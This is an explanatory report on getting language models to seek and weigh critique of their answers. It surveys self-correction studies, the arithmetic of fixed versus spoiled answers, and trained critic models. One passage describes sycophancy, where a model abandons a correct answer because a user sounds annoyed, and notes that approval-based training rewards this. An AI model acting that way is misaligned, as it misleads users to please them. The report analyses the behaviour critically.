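# Getting AI models to seek and weigh outside critique of their work

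## What it means for a model to seek and weigh critique

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent answers that are sometimes wrong. One way to correct the errors is to have someone or something point out what is wrong with an answer, then have the model revise it. Researchers have studied this under names such as self-correction, refinement and reflection, with conflicting results. Revision corrects many errors in some experiments but makes the answers worse overall in others. Part of the disagreement comes from looking only at the net result, without separately counting the wrong answers that revision corrected and the right answers that it made wrong.

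In this report, the author model is the model that produces the work being critiqued and makes any revisions. The critic is whatever comments on that work, whether a model, a tool or a person. A critique is a statement of what is wrong with a piece of work or how to improve it, not just a score.

### Draft, critique, revision

Suppose a shop sells pens at £3 each and takes 20% off the whole bill for any order of more than ten. What do twelve pens cost? The author model writes that twelve pens come to £36, that 20% of £36 is £7.20, and that the customer therefore pays £29.80. A critic objects that the subtraction is wrong, since 36 minus 7.20 is 28.80. The author model redoes the subtraction and returns £28.80.

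*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides the correction loop into an initial response, feedback and refinement. Some systems skip the written feedback and simply ask for a better answer, and some apply the loop to each reasoning step before the answer is finished. *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models* (Pan, Saxon and colleagues, 2024) compares the model that answers to a patient, the critic to a doctor and the reviser to a treatment. In its notation, the critic takes a question and an answer and returns feedback. The reviser takes all three and returns a new answer, but the set-up doesn't require it to follow the critic's recommendations.

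That freedom matters because critics make mistakes too. Suppose the critic had objected that the discount covers only the pens beyond the tenth, so that the bill is £34.80. The objection is specific and sounds competent, but it contradicts the question. To benefit from criticism, the author model has to request it only when needed, since a critique takes time and most sums don't need one. It also has to distinguish sound objections from unsound ones and make the corrections properly. Even after accepting that the subtraction is wrong, a model can still write £28.20.

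A model can notice an error without being able to correct it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) gave five models two attempts at 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions. On the second attempt, the models changed wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to tell where their errors were, but their accuracy hardly changed. The researchers then told each model whether its first answer was right, without revealing the correct option. On a question with four options, guessing among the remaining three would succeed a third of the time. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17% of their errors, GPT-4o 33%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-R1 41%. These are older models and the percentages will have dated, but the gap between noticing and correcting errors is a more durable finding. Models don't always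 notice their errors, either. When asked to guess the star rating behind a film review, the same models changed wrong answers barely more often than right ones.

Deciding whether to ask for critique is further complicated because spotting a wrong answer and predicting a useful revision are different tasks, as Zhang (2026) points out in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*. A model may be rightly unsure of its first answer and still replace it with another wrong one.

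### What each kind of critic can add

The simplest form of critique is self-review, in which the model that wrote the work is given a fresh instruction to look for faults. This brings in no new information, though it may prompt the model to use knowledge it failed to use while writing. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested for such failures by planting the same error in either the model's own reply or the user's message. When the model's reply contained the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, the model ended its turn without comment; when the user's message contained it, the model answered that the sum is 2. Across 14 open models, none trained for long explicit reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower, in relative terms, when the error was in the model's own turn. Planted errors are a favourable case, however. When models had made the errors themselves and left them uncorrected, moving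 the error to the user's message led to a correction only 4.3% to 10.8% of the time. Some of the remaining errors may be ones the models lacked the knowledge to correct wherever they appeared.

Another model can supply a fact, a method or a different habit of error that the author model lacks. A larger or more specialised model is the obvious choice, but a critic may also know less than the author. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, had two small models solve 500 arithmetic problems, first alone and then with the other's worked solution in view. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8% alone and 67.4% after reading Mistral's solutions. It corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but replaced 114 of its 419 right answers with wrong ones. Mistral rose from 34.6% to 85.2% after reading Llama's solutions. A worked solution is not quite a critique, and Reitich did not prompt either model to check the other's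 work, so the experiment is little guide to how well a model can judge advice when it tries. It does show that a weaker adviser can make a model much less accurate, even when the model had most of the answers right on its own.

Tools provide a different kind of evidence. If the author model writes a program and a test suite runs it, an error message records what happened during the run, which the model could not have learned by rereading its code. Kamoi and colleagues list code executors, proof assistants and search engines among the outside sources that researchers have used. A tool's evidence covers only what the tool checks, so a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes test results as better grounded in a program's behaviour than free-form self-critique, but adds that incomplete tests give only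 partial evidence.

A person may know things that aren't in any document the model can access. The pen buyer may know that the shop ended its offer yesterday, or that the question was about a different order. But Pan and colleagues note that people are slow and expensive, and a person's displeasure with an answer is not by itself a reason to think it false.

Some experiments use the answer key as the critic, but ordinary users don't have an answer key. Kamoi and colleagues call these designs unrealistic. They also warn about experiments that give a search engine to the critic but not to the author model. If accuracy then rises, the gain may come from the search rather than the critique, and letting the author model search before its first attempt might have worked as well.

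### Prompting, training and approval

There are two ways to get a model to use criticism, prompting and training. Prompting means putting instructions or examples into the text the model reads, such as "check each step and list any errors before you answer". This doesn't change the model's parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds), so the effect ends when that text is removed. Training changes the parameters, for example by using wrong answers followed by good corrections, so the new behaviour persists in later conversations.

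Reinforcement learning is another form of training. The model produces outputs, some procedure gives each a numerical reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make outputs with higher rewards more likely. For example, the reward might be 1 when a program passes its tests and 0 when it fails. The choice of reward matters because training increases whatever the reward measures.

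An approval signal is a rating or preference that records how much an evaluator liked an output and is used as a reward in training. Pan and colleagues describe the common version, in which human judgements of quality supply the reward. The critique in the pen example, "36 minus 7.20 is 28.80", is a claim that the author model can check and then accept or reject. A rating of two stars out of five contains no such claim and only shifts what the model tends to write in future.

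Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user beyond what the evidence supports. If the correct amount is £28.80, a model that changes its answer from £28.80 to £34.80 because the customer sounds annoyed is sycophantic. A model that corrects £29.80 to £28.80 after redoing the subtraction is not, although an observer would see both models change their answers after an objection. When evaluators prefer agreement, an approval signal rewards the sycophantic change as readily as the justified one.

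### Counting what revision repairs and what it spoils

When each answer is either right or wrong, revision can fix a wrong answer, break a right one, or leave an answer's correctness unchanged. Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before revision. The fix rate *r* is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right, and the break rate *h* is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong.

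Of the answers that started right, a fraction 1 − *h* survives, which contributes *a*(1 − *h*) to the final accuracy. The wrong answers make up a share 1 − *a* of the total, and revision repairs a fraction *r* of them. Hence

accuracy after revision = *a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Subtracting the starting accuracy *a* leaves a change of (1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*. Revision helps only if (1 − *a*)*r* exceeds *ah*, that is, if it repairs more answers than it spoils. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) published the formula in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, where they call 1 − *h* the "confidence level" and *r* the "critique score". Zhang and Reitich use equivalent forms. The formula is true by definition for any set of answers marked by the same rule before and after revision. Applying it to essays requires someone to decide what counts as a pass.

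If a model starts at 80% accuracy, with a fix rate of 30% and a break rate of 10%, revision lowers its accuracy to 78%, even though the fix rate is three times the break rate. Out of 1,000 answers, revision breaks 80 of the 800 right ones and fixes 60 of the 200 wrong ones, which leaves 780 right. A model with the same rates that starts at 50% improves to 60%, because revision breaks 50 answers and fixes 150.

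| Starting accuracy | Spoiled per 1,000 | Repaired per 1,000 | Accuracy after revision | Fix rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 150 | 60% | 10% |
| 75% | 75 | 75 | 75% | 30% |
| 80% | 80 | 60 | 78% | 40% |
| 90% | 90 | 30 | 84% | 90% |
| 95% | 95 | 15 | 87% | none suffices |

The last column comes from rearranging the condition to show that the fix rate must exceed *a*/(1 − *a*) times the break rate. That multiplier is 3 at a starting accuracy of 75% and 19 at 95%. At 95%, a critic has few wrong answers to fix and a careless one can break many right ones, so, as Reitich observes, no fix rate can make up for a break rate above one in nineteen.

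Zhang reports a real pair that behaves this way. Llama 3.1 70B, answering yes-or-no reading questions, and Llama 3.1 8B, solving school arithmetic problems, each fixed 35.0% of their wrong answers. The larger model broke only 5.4% of its right answers, but its accuracy still fell by 1.1 percentage points because about 89% of its answers were right at first. The smaller model broke 19.1% of its right answers, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points from 17.4%. That initial accuracy looks suspiciously low, since Yang and colleagues measured 71.0% for the slightly older Llama 3 8B on the same kind of problem. A better prompt would probably have avoided some of the initial errors, so some of the gain was probably just recovery from a poor first attempt.

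A high fix rate is therefore weak evidence on its own. When Yang and colleagues measured models on the same arithmetic test, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 23.9% of its errors, but its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. Qwen2.5-72B fixed only 7.5%, yet its accuracy rose from 95.7% to 95.9% because it changed only about one right answer in a thousand to a wrong one. Prompting that improves either the fix rate or the break rate tends to worsen the other. When the same researchers told Llama 3 8B to look for faults, its average fix rate over three tests rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but its break rate rose from 9.1% to 32.2%. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) also found training methods that made models correct themselves often without making them more accurate.

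Better procedures raise the fix rate and lower the break rate. *AMTFV* (2026), which tests a tool-based checker for mathematical answers, reports a fix rate of 18.4% and a break rate of 2.8%. The two methods it was compared with had fix rates of 9.4% and 12.2%, and break rates of 3.7% and 4.2%. Setting the change in the formula to zero gives a break-even accuracy of *r*/(*r* + *h*). If the rates held on other problems, the tool-based checker would help any model that starts below about 87% accuracy, while the other two methods would help only those that start below about 72% and 74%. *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) reports fix rates on initially wrong mathematics answers from four models, ranging from 10.2% for a self-reflection method to 38.7% for its own checking procedure, so the 30% in the worked example is optimistic but plausible.

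Repeating the loop moves accuracy towards that same value, *r*/(*r* + *h*), if the two rates stay constant from round to round, as *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives. In the worked example, the value is 75%. The model that started at 80% would fall to 78% and then 76.8%, while the one that started at 50% would rise to 60% and then 66%, with both approaching 75%.

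The comparison between the 50% model and the 80% model assumes constant fix and break rates, though, which is a simplification. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer errors but harder ones. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of those made by a stronger DeepSeek model, whose errors more often lay in how it had set up the problem. If so, the fix rate falls as starting accuracy rises, and the 80% model would end up below 78% unless its break rate also fell. The rates also depend on what material the model has when it revises. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28 of them. When the same model revised the same programs with extra material from a second model, it broke 100.

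## Self-review compared with outside critique

Self-review is the easiest kind of critique to get, since it needs only the author model and another prompt. Researchers have argued since 2023 about whether it makes answers more accurate. Much of the argument depends on how the system in the early experiments determined when to stop revising.

### Self-Refine and the answer key

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) described a procedure that later experiments still use as a baseline. A single model writes a draft, comments on it and rewrites it using the comments, with a separate prompt for each step. The prompts contain examples of good feedback, which point to particular words or lines and propose a concrete change. For instance, if a program adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop, the comment might be that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula N(N + 1)/2.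 The prompt for each rewrite includes all earlier drafts and comments. The process ends after a fixed number of rounds, at most four in the paper's experiments, or when the feedback contains a signal to stop.

The researchers tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some of the largest gains came on tasks where a person or a model judged which output was better. In written dialogue, the judges preferred GPT-4's revised reply 74.6% of the time and its first reply 25.4%. On school arithmetic, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1% and GPT-3.5's didn't improve. The difficulty was finding the errors. ChatGPT's feedback found no problem with 94% of the arithmetic answers, although only about 75% were right, so it must have passed at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gains rose to five points or more.

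Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much depends on that outside source. Earlier papers had reported large gains on reasoning tests by comparing each answer with the answer key and stopping as soon as it was right. Under the same rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions). But the system never revises a right answer under this rule, so the break rate is zero by design, and even blind guessing would raise the score. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so two guesses among the remaining four would repair half of the errors, while GPT-3.5's two rounds of revision repaired about 57%.

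The gains vanished once the model had to decide for itself whether to keep an answer. After two rounds, GPT-3.5 had fallen slightly to 74.7% on the arithmetic and sharply to 41.8% on the multiple-choice questions, where the wrong options often look relevant and a request to find problems pushes the model towards one of them. On the arithmetic, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama 2 from 62.0% to 36.5%. Better prompts reduced the losses but produced no gain. With its best prompt, GPT-4 Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one answer in a sample of 200 questions. The evidence that self-review didn't help these models is therefore stronger than the evidence that it always hurt them.

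Huang and colleagues also found that some gains came from a poor first prompt. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, and revision had raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When they stated the task's requirements clearly in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revising with the Self-Refine prompts lowered the score to 75.1%. Some later researchers have adjusted their tests to account for this. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), for example, runs Self-Refine with generic feedback prompts because task-specific ones can inflate Self-Refine's results.

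Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found no study in which a prompted model had successfully corrected itself on general tasks. They found that self-correction did work with reliable outside feedback, with large-scale training, and on some tasks exceptionally suited to it. The 2026 studies have made it clearer which tasks are suited to it.

### Where self-review helps

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on each of its tasks, which were chosen because a second look might help. Self-review helped most clearly on Boolean satisfiability, where the model receives a list of clauses such as "x1 is true or x2 is false" and must find values that make every clause true. Finding them can take a long search, but checking a proposed set takes one pass through the list. On 234 such problems, self-review raised accuracy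 from 34.6% to 65.0% for Mistral Large, from 75.6% to 93.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 97.0% to 100% for Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of reasoning puzzles, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. They report changes as shares of all answers, which doesn't show what share of its right answers a model gave up. The fix rates below are recalculated as percentages of the answers that started wrong, and the break rates as percentages of those that started right.

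| Model | Satisfiability (fix / break) | BBEH, open answers | BBEH, multiple choice | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50 / 6 | 15 / 24 | 12 / 35 | 10 / 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 / 0 | 14 / 24 | 20 / 38 | 12 / 77 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68 / 1 | 22 / 7 | 11 / 8 | 17 / 63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58 / 1 | 24 / 25 | 27 / 23 | 19 / 52 |
| Gemini Pro (3 Pro; 2.5 Pro in the last column) | 100 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 25 / 3 | 16 / 27 |

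On the satisfiability problems, the models corrected at least half of their errors and rarely spoiled a right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%, a statistically significant gain, but it abandoned 17 of its 27 right answers. It still gained overall because it started with 173 wrong answers, and correcting a small share of them outweighed the losses. This looks more like answering again from scratch than reviewing, and a fresh attempt might have done as well. Stav and colleagues didn't compare revision with repeated sampling or voting, so we can't tell from their results whether revision was a good use of the second call.

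Within BBEH, the researchers had two stronger models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, rate 23 kinds of puzzle by how easy the answers are to verify and how much reasoning they take. The average gain from self-review correlated with both ratings (0.65 and 0.54). Logic-grid puzzles gained 16.2 points, while film recommendations lost 4.3. There were exceptions, such as a geometry task that was rated high for reasoning but lost 2.1 points. Ratings by language models are also only a rough guide. Still, the pattern makes sense, because reviewing an answer that the model has no way to test mostly gives it an opportunity to change that answer.

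A model can also revise too readily. In Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on 98.7% of turns and its score fell. Gemini 3 Pro replaced 38.4% of its clues and improved.

Zhang tested a broader set of 29 open-weight models on tasks not chosen to favour revision, with less encouraging results. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on arithmetic, and 9 of 26 on judging whether a set of correlations supports a causal claim. On the reading questions, Zhang also compared five revision instructions across 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, but the neutral one, which told the model to keep its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it, lowered it least. A review can also be too cautious. When OLMo 3 7B reviewed its arithmetic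 answers with a default of keeping them, it never changed one from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the number correct stayed at 533.

Zhang then trained a small classifier to decide from the first answer alone whether to run the revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on the reading questions, always revising cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, but revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. On the causal questions, revision would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the classifier allowed none of those revisions. Zhang calls these results exploratory, partly because surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on fresh questions. The results still support testing a revision procedure on a labelled sample for each model and task, and comparing it with leaving every answer unrevised.

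### Whether stronger models make deeper errors

A model reviewing its own work may fail to detect that its answer is wrong, to locate the wrong step, or to correct it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* tested these three abilities separately, using only the solutions that models got wrong on 500 of the harder GSM8K problems. There were 30 wrong solutions from DeepSeek-Chat, 168 from GPT-3.5 and 148 from Claude 3 Haiku.

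GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong, DeepSeek 56.7% and Claude 10.1%. When asked instead to check the solution and correct any errors, Claude fixed 29.1%, GPT-3.5 26.8% and DeepSeek 16.7%. Claude evidently fixed many errors it would not have reported, presumably by solving the problem again. Giving the two weaker models their own guesses about where the error lay lowered their fix rates, to 12.8% for Claude and 15.5% for GPT-3.5. The paper concludes that such hints hurt all three models, but its table shows DeepSeek correcting 8 errors with the hint and 5 without.

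The two weaker models thus corrected errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of the stronger one. The paper's explanation is that stronger models make deeper errors, in how they set up a problem rather than in the arithmetic. This is plausible but has little evidence behind it. DeepSeek corrected 5 errors out of 30, and three more would have matched GPT-3.5's rate. The evidence about the kinds of error is weaker still, because each model classified its own errors. DeepSeek's reported shares of 44%, 33% and 22% can't be shares of 30 errors, though they would fit four, three and two errors out of nine.

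The gap was much larger when the models had up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 then corrected 67.9% of its errors and Claude 60.8%, compared with 20.0% for DeepSeek. A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the paper defines this measure as the best correction rate reached across the rounds, and choosing the best round requires the answer key. The measure also includes only answers that were wrong at the start, so it does not measure how many correct answers three rounds would have made wrong.

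The results from Stav and colleagues offer an independent check. If stronger models made deeper errors, the fix rates in the table should fall from Mistral Large at the top, the weakest model at the outset on every test, to Gemini Pro at the bottom, the strongest. The rates rise from 50% to 100% on the satisfiability problems and mostly rise on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini Pro has the lowest fix rate only on the open BBEH puzzles, at 9%, and the rates for the other four models show no decline there. Its low break rate distinguishes Gemini Pro more consistently.

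The satisfiability result suggests narrowing the hypothesis so that depth matters only where checking an answer means repeating the reasoning behind it. In a satisfiability problem, a wrong set of values fails some clause however subtle the reasoning that produced it, so the model can find the error without retracing that reasoning. Even where checking does mean repeating the reasoning, strong models' errors may be hard to fix just because they occur on the hardest problems. Separating the two explanations would require comparing a strong and a weak model on problems that both got wrong.

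### Whose error it appears to be

Models can also fail to correct an error because of where it appears. Tsui uses the term "self-correction blind spot" for a model's failure to correct a planted error in its own reply that it would correct in a user's message. Adding the word "Wait" after the faulty text got models to correct errors they had missed, so at least some of the failures were not due to missing knowledge. Tsui traced the gap to training conversations, which seldom show an assistant catching its own mistake.

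The software that runs a chat model labels each piece of text with its origin, such as a user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of this label. The researchers inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's reasoning and kept the tasks on which the model continued without objecting. They then told the model to audit its work and name any wrong result. In some runs the claim appeared only in the model's reasoning, while in others an identical copy also appeared as a user's message, a calculator's output or a note in the system's memory.

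Models objected to an erroneous claim far more often when it also appeared under an outside label. Llama 3.3 70B never identified the error when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but it did so in 60% of cases when a user's message repeated the claim and in 86.7% when a memory note did. For Qwen2.5-72B, the memory note raised the rate from 16.7% to 70%. At least one outside label produced a significant increase in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, each tested on 30 problems.

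Repetition alone doesn't explain this. Placing a second copy inside Qwen's own reasoning raised the rate by only 6.7 points. Setting the copy apart with tags that named no source brought the rate to 40%, and the memory label added the remaining 30 points. Warning Qwen that its earlier thoughts might contain errors was less effective, with rates between 0% and 23.3%.

These percentages count explicit objections, not correct answers. Models often worked out the right result without mentioning the error, and the labels made no significant difference to final accuracy, although 30 problems are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The researchers had also selected tasks on which the models had already failed to object. Another experiment in the same paper does bear on final answers. On arithmetic that Qwen had previously solved, it adopted a false claim planted in its own reasoning about 83%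 of the time, but adopted the same claim from an outside source at most 3.3% of the time. But when instructed to treat the memory note as true and not to verify it, Qwen adopted the claim 70% of the time.

A simple way to set up a review is to start a new conversation, present the draft as somebody else's work and ask for specific faults, without vouching for the draft in the instructions. How much this would improve real work is uncertain, because in Tsui's tests, moving an error to the user's message seldom helped when the models had made the error themselves.

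The result also matters for experiments in which a second model seems to have better judgement than the author model. Part of the second model's advantage may come from being shown the work as someone else's. A fair comparison would give the author model the same work in the same form, in a fresh conversation, and check whether the second model still does better.

### Critics that bring new information

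A tool can give the model a fact it lacks, which a new label can't do. In CRITIC, a method Gou and colleagues proposed in 2023, the model checks its output with tools and revises it based on the results. In their survey, Kamoi and colleagues list the CRITIC paper among those reporting that models fail to correct themselves under at least some conditions. They also found that correction works well on tasks where reliable outside feedback is available.

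*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) is the best recent comparison between self-review and a human critic. The researchers took good answers to 500 difficult requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and had a model damage each in four ways, such as omitting an essential detail or reversing a condition. One damaged answer recommended a database command without the clause that limited it to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback written as a user might write it. The researchers repeated the test with 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations.

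| Model revising the answer | Damaged answers: without / with feedback | Real conversations: without / with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% / 95.6% | 70% / 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.2% / 80.8% | 26% / 53% |

The figures are the shares of revisions that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged to have resolved the problem. (For Qwen3-8B on the damaged answers, the paper's text gives 42.7% and 77.9% instead.) Gemini 3 Flash found most of the planted faults unaided, but feedback removed about two-thirds of the remaining failures. Qwen3-8B gained more in absolute terms, but even with feedback it didn't reach the success rate Gemini 3 Flash achieved alone.

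More informative feedback helped more. Qwen3-8B resolved 59.5% of the damaged answers when the user said only that something was wrong, 65.9% when the user identified the problem, and 80.8% when the user explained the remedy. Telling the model that an error exists already helps, because it no longer has to decide whether to look for one. When the user explains the remedy, the task is close to a test of whether the model can follow instructions.

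These results probably overstate the value of user feedback. In the damaged answers, the model that introduced the fault also wrote the feedback, so the complaint was about a real problem. Actual users are sometimes mistaken, and the experiment provides no break rate for bad advice. For the real conversations, the researchers first excluded complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan. Less than half of the feedback passed that filter. The automatic judgements were also less reliable for the real conversations. Their agreement with a human annotator, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the damaged answers.

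Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model is a poor substitute for the user when it lacks the same knowledge as the model it is reviewing. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose between two revisions in cases where Gemini 3 Flash had fixed the fault only with feedback. It picked the revision with the fix just 54.6% of the time for the damaged answers and 34% for the real conversations. Separately, Gemini 3 Flash compared pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B. It picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when it could also have fixed the fault unaided, but 72.2% when it had needed feedback. A reviewer with much the same abilities as the author is therefore least dependable on errors the author can't fix without feedback.

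A model can know the right answer and still critique its own work poorly. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) showed eight small models the correct answer to each question they had got wrong. Each model then had to write itself a hint that didn't reveal the answer, and try again using the hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average, and some of that gain might have come from simply having a second attempt, since the models retried only questions they had failed. Many of the hints were vague, repetitive or illogical, and longer hints were associated with smaller improvements. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, so stronger ones may well do better.

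### Training a model to correct itself

The experiments so far changed only what the model read, but training can make correction part of how it answers. In 2024 Kumar and colleagues introduced SCoRe, which, as Zhang describes it, uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to correct itself over several turns. In 2025 Ma and colleagues introduced S²R, which trains a model to verify and correct its answers, using rewards for the final outcome and signals about the intermediate steps.

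Unlike a prompt to look for faults, a reward for a correct final answer discourages a model from changing right answers to wrong ones. But the model can also earn that reward by getting the first answer right and changing nothing, so a better score after training doesn't prove that it has learned to correct errors. Comparing how often it fixes wrong answers and spoils right ones before and after training would show more, provided the starting accuracy is reported too.

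Models trained to reason at length before answering, often with reinforcement learning, seem less subject to the blind spot. In a small check of 57 trials by Chen and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error every time, even when it appeared only in the model's own reasoning. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B did so in 76.7% of cases, which left little room for an outside label to improve the result.

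A further round of review still helps such models on some tasks. In Zhang's tests, it raised arithmetic accuracy from 87.2% to 90.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Phi-4-reasoning-plus gained 7.3 points on the causal questions, but on arithmetic it corrected 27 wrong answers and made 31 correct ones wrong. Many of its arithmetic traces had hit a length limit before finishing, so that loss may not reflect how the model performs when it has room to finish. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the training, because the models differ in other ways.

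### Choosing the source

The choice of critic should depend on what could show that the answer is wrong. If a tool can test the relevant property, it should be run and its result given to the model that wrote the answer. If the answer depends on something only the user knows, the user should be asked what is wrong with it rather than whether it is satisfactory.

Where neither is available, self-review is reasonable if the model can check the answer without repeating the reasoning that produced it, for instance against a list of requirements. The model should do the review in a fresh conversation, with an instruction to keep the answer unless it finds a specific fault. If the likely problem is missing knowledge, it is better to use a different model that is known to be better at that kind of task.

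When no source meets these conditions, it is better to keep the first answer, or to use the extra computation to generate several independent answers and take a vote. If a task recurs often enough to justify the effort, developers can test critics on a sample with known answers and keep one only if it corrects more answers than it spoils.

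## Training a critic whose comments help

When no available critic corrects more answers than it spoils, developers can try to train a better one, but they have to decide what to reward. There is no answer key for comments on a faulty program, and several quite different comments could lead to the same repair. The first trained critics learned from critiques that people wrote or from people's preferences between two critiques. Newer methods reward a critique according to how well the author model does after reading it.

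### Critics trained on human judgements

A model may detect faults that its critiques never mention. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders et al., 2022) measured this by comparing two ways of choosing the best of several answers. One uses a discriminator, a model trained to predict whether an answer is open to criticism. The other picks the answer with the least severe critique. If the discriminator picks better answers, the model's critiques leave out some of what it can detect. The author model would then learn that something was wrong without learning what to change.

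Choosing by critique beat the discriminator on addition, alphabetical sorting and a reading test called RACE, but a person had checked whether each critique was valid, and the discriminator had no such help. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could explain faults it couldn't detect. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers replaced the person with a model's prediction of how helpful each critique was. A critic that works without supervision needs that ability too, since it has to know which of its objections are sound.

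In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", even though most of that data was not code.

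The preference figure is the weaker evidence. Human preferences had also shaped the reward, so a critique that sounded convincing could earn a high reward and be preferred without being true. The bug counts are stronger evidence, but a critic can find more bugs by flagging more things, and these critics did invent some. An invented bug can lead a person into a mistake they would otherwise have avoided. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone but invented fewer.

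### What a deployed reviewer needs

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer and calls the company's earlier critic, CriticGPT, unsuitable for practical deployment. Most earlier reviewers saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code, while the new one can read the whole repository and run programs. When the researchers gave GPT-5 that access, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved it further.

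They also chose to miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a noisy reviewer. Their estimate of what a comment is worth is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 15. A comment with probability *p* of being right is then worth 60*p* − 5 − 15(1 − *p*) minutes, which is positive once *p* exceeds about 27%. A comment about a typo that would save 3 minutes isn't worth making even if it is certainly right, since it takes 5 minutes to check. For training models that write code, however, Trębacz and colleagues prefer an over-sensitive check, because the check is automatic and its false alarms don't use up anyone's patience.

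Developers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. In a separate breakdown, they did so after 53% of comments on code written by people and 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This measure is more informative than asking whether people liked a comment, but a developer may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer, and Codex often helped to make the change. When the reviewer was given less computation, its ability to find known bugs fell more sharply for Codex's code than for human code. That is a reason for caution, because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed Codex's code. OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK*, a guide for developers, sets up a reviewer by prompting a general model, GPT-5.5, to look for problems with correctness, performance and security.

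### Rewarding the critique by the revision

Researchers can reward a critique of a program without asking anyone to judge it. They give the critique to the author model, which revises the program, and base the reward on whether the revision passes its tests. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method called CTRL based on this idea. Both the critic and the author model started as Qwen2.5-Coder, but training changed only the critic's parameters.

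Most critiques don't lead to a successful revision, so reinforcement learning from scratch would have produced few rewards. Xie and colleagues therefore trained the critic on examples first. To create them, they ran each program and gave the critic a hint based on the outcome, such as the exact error message when some tests failed. The critic then learned to write the resulting critique without the hint. In the second stage, the critic wrote several critiques of each program, and reinforcement learning favoured those whose revisions passed every test.

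The table shows results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. The fix and break rates are recalculated because the paper's figures add up only if they are read as shares of all programs.

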